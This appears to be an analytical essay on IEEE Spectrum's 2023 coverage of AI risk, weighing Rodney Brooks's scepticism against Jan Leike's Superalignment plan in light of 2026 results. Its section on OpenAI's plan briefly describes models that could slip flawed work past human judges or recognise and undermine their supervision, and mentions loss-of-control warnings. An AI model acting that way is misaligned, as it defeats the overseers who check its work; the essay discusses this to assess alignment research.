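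Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progressed rapidly. A scorecard might list an expert who held both views as a "maybe", even though the estimates are quite definite.

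### Doomsayers and "sci-fi twaddle"

The scorecard's introduction is lively, and its jokes mostly target people who fear an AI catastrophe. The editors call Bostrom "one of the earliest doomsayers", a word people normally use for cranks, although the argument they attribute to him applies only if someone builds an AGI far more capable than humans. They write that LeCun rejects the scenarios as "sci-fi twaddle". The article doesn't put that phrase in quotation marks, so readers can't tell whether LeCun or an editor chose it. The introduction contains no similarly belittling word for people who dismiss the danger.

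The headline, by contrast, uses the word "apocalypse", which suggests the end of the world. The phrase in the text, "civilizational havoc", could describe a disaster that most people survived. The Decoder's summary called this "doomsday", so its readers saw a more extreme version of the question than the one *Spectrum* had described.

Between Bostrom and LeCun, the editors placed researchers who worried that AI would disrupt employment, worsen bias and spread propaganda and fakes on a massive scale. The paragraph ends with "Worrisome? Yes, extremely so. Apocalyptic? No." It is unclear whether this is the middle group's opinion or the magazine's own judgement of these dangers.

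The first reading fits better, since the rest of the paragraph summarizes other people's opinions. But the editors named nobody in the group and left out the usual signs of reported speech, so the lines read as the magazine's own judgment. That judgment is hard to dispute for the dangers listed, because biased software and lost jobs would not end the world, but it leaves open whether some other danger might. A hurried reader could easily conclude that *Spectrum* had considered whether AI could end the world and ruled it out.

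The middle group is also a doubtful category, because it implies that people who worry about propaganda and jobs don't also worry about extinction. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a majority gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 5% chance, so many respondents must have held both views. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Researchers like these belong at neither end of *Spectrum*'s range, but "Apocalyptic? No" misrepresents them.

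The editors described the pause letter fairly well. They said it asked laboratories to pause "giant AI experiments", which is more accurate than the "cessation of research" in Anderson's April article. They also noted that no pause had followed, though the letter had made AI safety a subject of everyday conversation. They were less careful with the extinction statement. They wrote that its signatories urged the world "to take seriously" the risk of extinction from AI, which leaves out the call to make reducing that risk a global priority and the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

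The comparison is the most debatable part of the statement. Almost anyone can agree to take a risk seriously, but ranking it with nuclear war affects budgets, treaties and governments' attention. An engineer might reasonably ask whether a danger from machines that did not yet exist should be ranked that high. *Spectrum* left the comparison out, so its readers had no chance to ask. In December, the magazine's year-end list shortened the description further, to "a statement about existential risk", which also dropped the word "extinction".

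### Hinton and the field since 2023

Hinton has since moved from warning about the risk to supporting a specific demand. In 2023 he declined to offer any solution, and that May he told his audience that competition made the development of AI inevitable. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a conditional ban. The two positions are compatible, since a person can demand a ban without expecting to get one.

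Others have become more alarmed about timing. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His 2023 estimates covered the ten years after powerful AI arrived, whenever that might be.

Opinion among ordinary researchers may have shifted too. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents in 2023 what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress and 39% chose faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but support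 for slowing down was no longer limited to people who sign open letters.

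## The interviews with Rodney Brooks and Jan Leike, and how the magazine summed up the year

Besides the scorecard, *Spectrum* ran long interviews with two researchers with opposing views. Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory until 2007, thought people were greatly overestimating GPT-4. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, was preparing for machines much more capable than GPT-4.

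### Performance and competence

Glenn Zorpette interviewed Brooks for "Just Calm Down About GPT-4 Already" at a summit where Brooks was receiving IEEE's 2023 Founders Medal. Judging by the long extract in *Rodney Brooks Talks about AI*, Zorpette had more or less accepted Brooks's view before asking anything. He introduced the worry about large language models as "a textbook example" of the anxiety that often follows a technical triumph. He also answered his own question about AGI, telling Brooks his impression was that Brooks did not expect it within a decade or so. "You're exactly right," Brooks replied. Interviewers often ask leading questions of guests whose opinions are well known, but such questions are a poor way to test those opinions.

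Brooks's main point was that people mistake performance for competence. Performance is how well someone does a particular task, and competence is the wider ability we infer from it. His example was a Google program that labelled a photograph as people playing Frisbee in the park. If a person gave that description, we would assume they also knew that people can't eat a Frisbee or throw one ten miles, and that a snowstorm would spoil the game. That assumption is nearly always right about people, who learn about Frisbees by living among objects, weather and other people. According to Brooks, generalising in this way fails for AI systems. A program can learn to match captions to pictures without learning any of the rest.

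Brooks applied this to language models in a remark that other outlets picked up. Tangermann's *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize* reported his view that the models are good at "saying what an answer should sound like", which he distinguished from what an answer should be. He thought they could not become AGI because they had no underlying model of the world, only correlations between words. When he tried them on obscure programming problems, they answered with complete confidence but were wrong half the time. He would spend two or three hours following a bad hint, report that it had failed, and get another.

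Brooks did expect the models to be useful if developers "box things in", according to KOAA, an American television station. He scorned predictions about jobs. He had traced a government report's claim that lawyers would disappear within ten years to a single English barrister who, he said, knew nothing about AI.

### Brooks's argument in full

Brooks had made the argument at greater length two months earlier in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, posted on his own website. He noted that the models work by adding one likely word at a time, and concluded that they "cannot reason" and do not even know that there is a world.

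Brooks's best evidence is a wrong answer he got from ChatGPT. He was moving a program he had worked on for over 30 years from an older Mac to one with Apple's new M1 chip, and his method of letting the program run instructions it had just written to memory had stopped working. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him several clear paragraphs about the M1 that were accurate for the older machine but completely wrong for the new one. A human expert who wrote so fluently about the M1 would almost certainly have known the difference.

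Most of the failures he collected came from ChatGPT before GPT-4, so they show little about the newer model. For GPT-4 he relied on OpenAI's own documents, in which the company warned that the model still made up facts, often more convincingly than earlier models had. This is a stronger point than the failures he collected, because users may find a model's errors harder to catch if they become more plausible as it improves.

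Brooks also argued from history, listing more than 20 AI technologies that people had taken as signs of imminent human-level intelligence, including two generations of chess programs and three of self-driving cars. None had lived up to the early hype, though nearly all had lasting effects that nobody had foreseen. This is only moderate evidence about the next technology, because any method that finally succeeded would also come after a long run of disappointments. Brooks saw this problem himself, and said that being right about every previous cycle had perhaps made him "a grumpy old guy who thinks he's seen it all".

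The practical part of his argument was about the person in the loop, who notices and repairs the machine's mistakes. A reader of a machine translation works out what a garbled phrase must mean, and a remote operator takes over when a hospital robot has trouble. *Spectrum*'s readers might have recognised the idea from *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (Brooks, 2021), which said that nearly every successful use of AI either has such a person or is one where failure would do little harm. In the 2023 essay, Brooks added that language models become dangerous when the people relying on them, such as young children, don't know that they have to check the output.

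### Brooks's claims and the results of 2026

Brooks's claim that these systems cannot reason has proved a poor guide to what they would become. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller, closed part of that space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. In November, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s.

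Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the first proof, which is directly relevant to Brooks's remark about how answers sound. A proof checker tests only whether each step follows from the ones before, so it would reject the work of a system that could only imitate how a proof sounds.

Brooks qualified his claim about GPTs by predicting that if they ever produced original work, the originality would come from "some other sort of engine attached to them". Developers have changed their training methods a good deal since 2023, so a strict reader could argue that his claim about the GPTs of that year still stands. But he had also told people in January 2023 that very powerful AI was not around the corner, and whether he was right about that does not depend on which component does the reasoning.

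A brilliant theorem-prover might be hopeless at everything else, so paid freelance work is a better test of breadth. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the results were at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 thirteen months later. Together with the proofs, these results make it very hard to maintain the view the scorecard attributed to Brooks, that the field had come no closer to general intelligence in 30 years.

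His practical argument still holds, because the same result shows that the agent fell short of a professional on nearly 59% of the projects. A client who cannot tell in advance which ones it will fail still needs a competent person to check the work.

His warning about inferring competence from performance has held up too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. A person who answers an easy question correctly can usually do so again when it is worded slightly differently. For a 2026 model, that is likely but not certain, so one correct answer is still weaker evidence of competence than it would be from a person.

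In his essay, Brooks made nine predictions for the years to 2030. He expected software resembling existing products to become easier to build, and by October 2026 mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products had appeared, according to 404 Media. His prediction that no viable robot would make serious use of GPTs looks much less likely to hold. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) observe in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that technologists have been forecasting a turning point for robotics since late 2022. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That was a proof of concept, so the prediction hasn't failed yet.

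Brooks publishes a yearly review of his own predictions. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes a section on what had surprised him and what he had missed eight years before, along with new predictions about language models and humanoid robots.

### Leike and OpenAI's plan

*Spectrum*'s second long interview, "OpenAI's Moonshot: Solving the AI Alignment Problem", followed OpenAI's announcement of a new project on 5 July 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) presented a team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to solve within four years the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the target date was mid-2027.

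OpenAI described the problem as one of supervision. Developers commonly align models by training them towards the answers that human judges prefer. This works only if the judges can tell good answers from bad ones. If a system much smarter than its judges wrote a long program with a subtle flaw, they might approve it, and the training would then reward the flaw.

OpenAI's proposed solution was to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, run it on a great deal of computing power, and use it to help align stronger systems. Building the first such system involved three kinds of work:

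- **Training.** Other AI systems would help people evaluate answers too difficult for them to judge alone. The team would also study how a model extends what it has learned from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise.
- **Validation.** Automated tools would search for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
- **Stress testing.** Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether their methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

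The obvious difficulty is that the first automated researcher must itself be trustworthy. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the money and attention but could not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. Leike gave a partial answer in an interview with Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but he thought researchers needed only to align the next generation of models, which was substantially easier, and those models could then help with the generation after. However, each generation inherits any mistake its predecessors missed.

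OpenAI pledged the project 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". People often shortened this to 20% of the company's computing power, which is a much larger promise for a company that keeps buying more. If OpenAI's total had quadrupled during the four years, the pledged amount would have been 5% of it.

Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, about ten months into the four-year project. According to TIME, he accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety and wrote that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic that month.

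### Where Brooks and Leike disagreed

Brooks and OpenAI agreed about many of GPT-4's faults, and Brooks took some of his evidence from the company's own report. They disagreed about what its successes implied. Brooks argued that strong results on particular tasks were no evidence of general intelligence, because a machine's competence cannot be inferred from its performance. In its announcement, OpenAI conceded that superintelligence seemed far off but said it could arrive within the decade. The company said it was preparing for the harder case because it was uncertain how fast AI would progress.

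The results of 2026 favour OpenAI on this question, but they don't prove that anyone could have predicted them from GPT-4, since a prediction made in 2023 could turn out right even if the reasoning behind it was bad.

Brooks's essay does not address the separate question of whether to study a danger before the system that poses it exists. He objected to mistaken predictions because they make people fear things that will not happen, a complaint about beliefs rather than research. Someone could agree with everything he said about GPT-4 and still want a few dozen people working on alignment in case he was wrong.

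A better objection to early work is that researchers may prepare for the wrong machine. A method that catches a misaligned model in 2023 might fail on one able to recognise and undermine its supervision, and OpenAI admitted in a footnote that its assumptions could break down in this way. But if superintelligence might arrive within ten years and the safety work needs four, researchers who waited for the system to appear would be late. OpenAI's plan also let researchers test many of their ideas on existing models, so the work did not have to be speculative. On balance, the case for starting early seems much stronger, even for someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely.

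The team's original deadline is about six months away, and researchers disagree about how much of the problem remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency once put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 40–50% and has since lowered it to 5–8%. Transformer's own view, given in the headline, is that alignment isn't solved.

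### The year-end list

In the introduction to its year-end list of 27 December 2023, *Spectrum* recalled that "important and credible people freaked out" that spring. The phrase acknowledges the worried experts' standing but makes them sound slightly hysterical. It is kinder than the scorecard's "doomsayers", but still a strange description of people who had asked for outside audits.

The introduction to "IEEE Spectrum's Top AI Stories of 2023" describes possible consequences ranging from "somewhat troubling to existentially bad". This is a fairer account of what they feared than the scorecard, which did not allow for people who worried about both.

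The editors then listed the pause letter, the extinction statement, the first international summit on AI safety, an American executive order and the European Union's AI Act in one sentence, as though each had led to the next. But the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter.

The Leike interview came ninth. The editors called alignment "legitimately an important issue", where "legitimately" suggests that they expected readers to doubt it. They also wrote that OpenAI was looking for ways to research "a problem that doesn't yet exist", because superintelligent systems don't yet exist. This is true of the danger but misleading about the research, because OpenAI's researchers already had to work out how people could supervise a system when they couldn't judge its answers. The editors added that the company was devoting "serious resources"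 to the work, but less than five months later Leike was complaining that his team could not get them.

*Spectrum* ranked the articles by how much time readers spent on them, which is a better measure of interest than clicks, since someone misled by a headline usually leaves quickly. But if the editors added up all readers' time, 10,000 people spending six minutes each would count the same as 30,000 spending two, so a long interview could outrank a short report that reached three times as many people. The Leike interview also had only about four months to gather readers, while an article from January had nearly twelve, so the interview's ninth place may understate its appeal. The ranking doesn't show whether readers found Leike convincing, since a sceptical engineer looking for the flaw in his plan might have spent longer on the page than an admirer.
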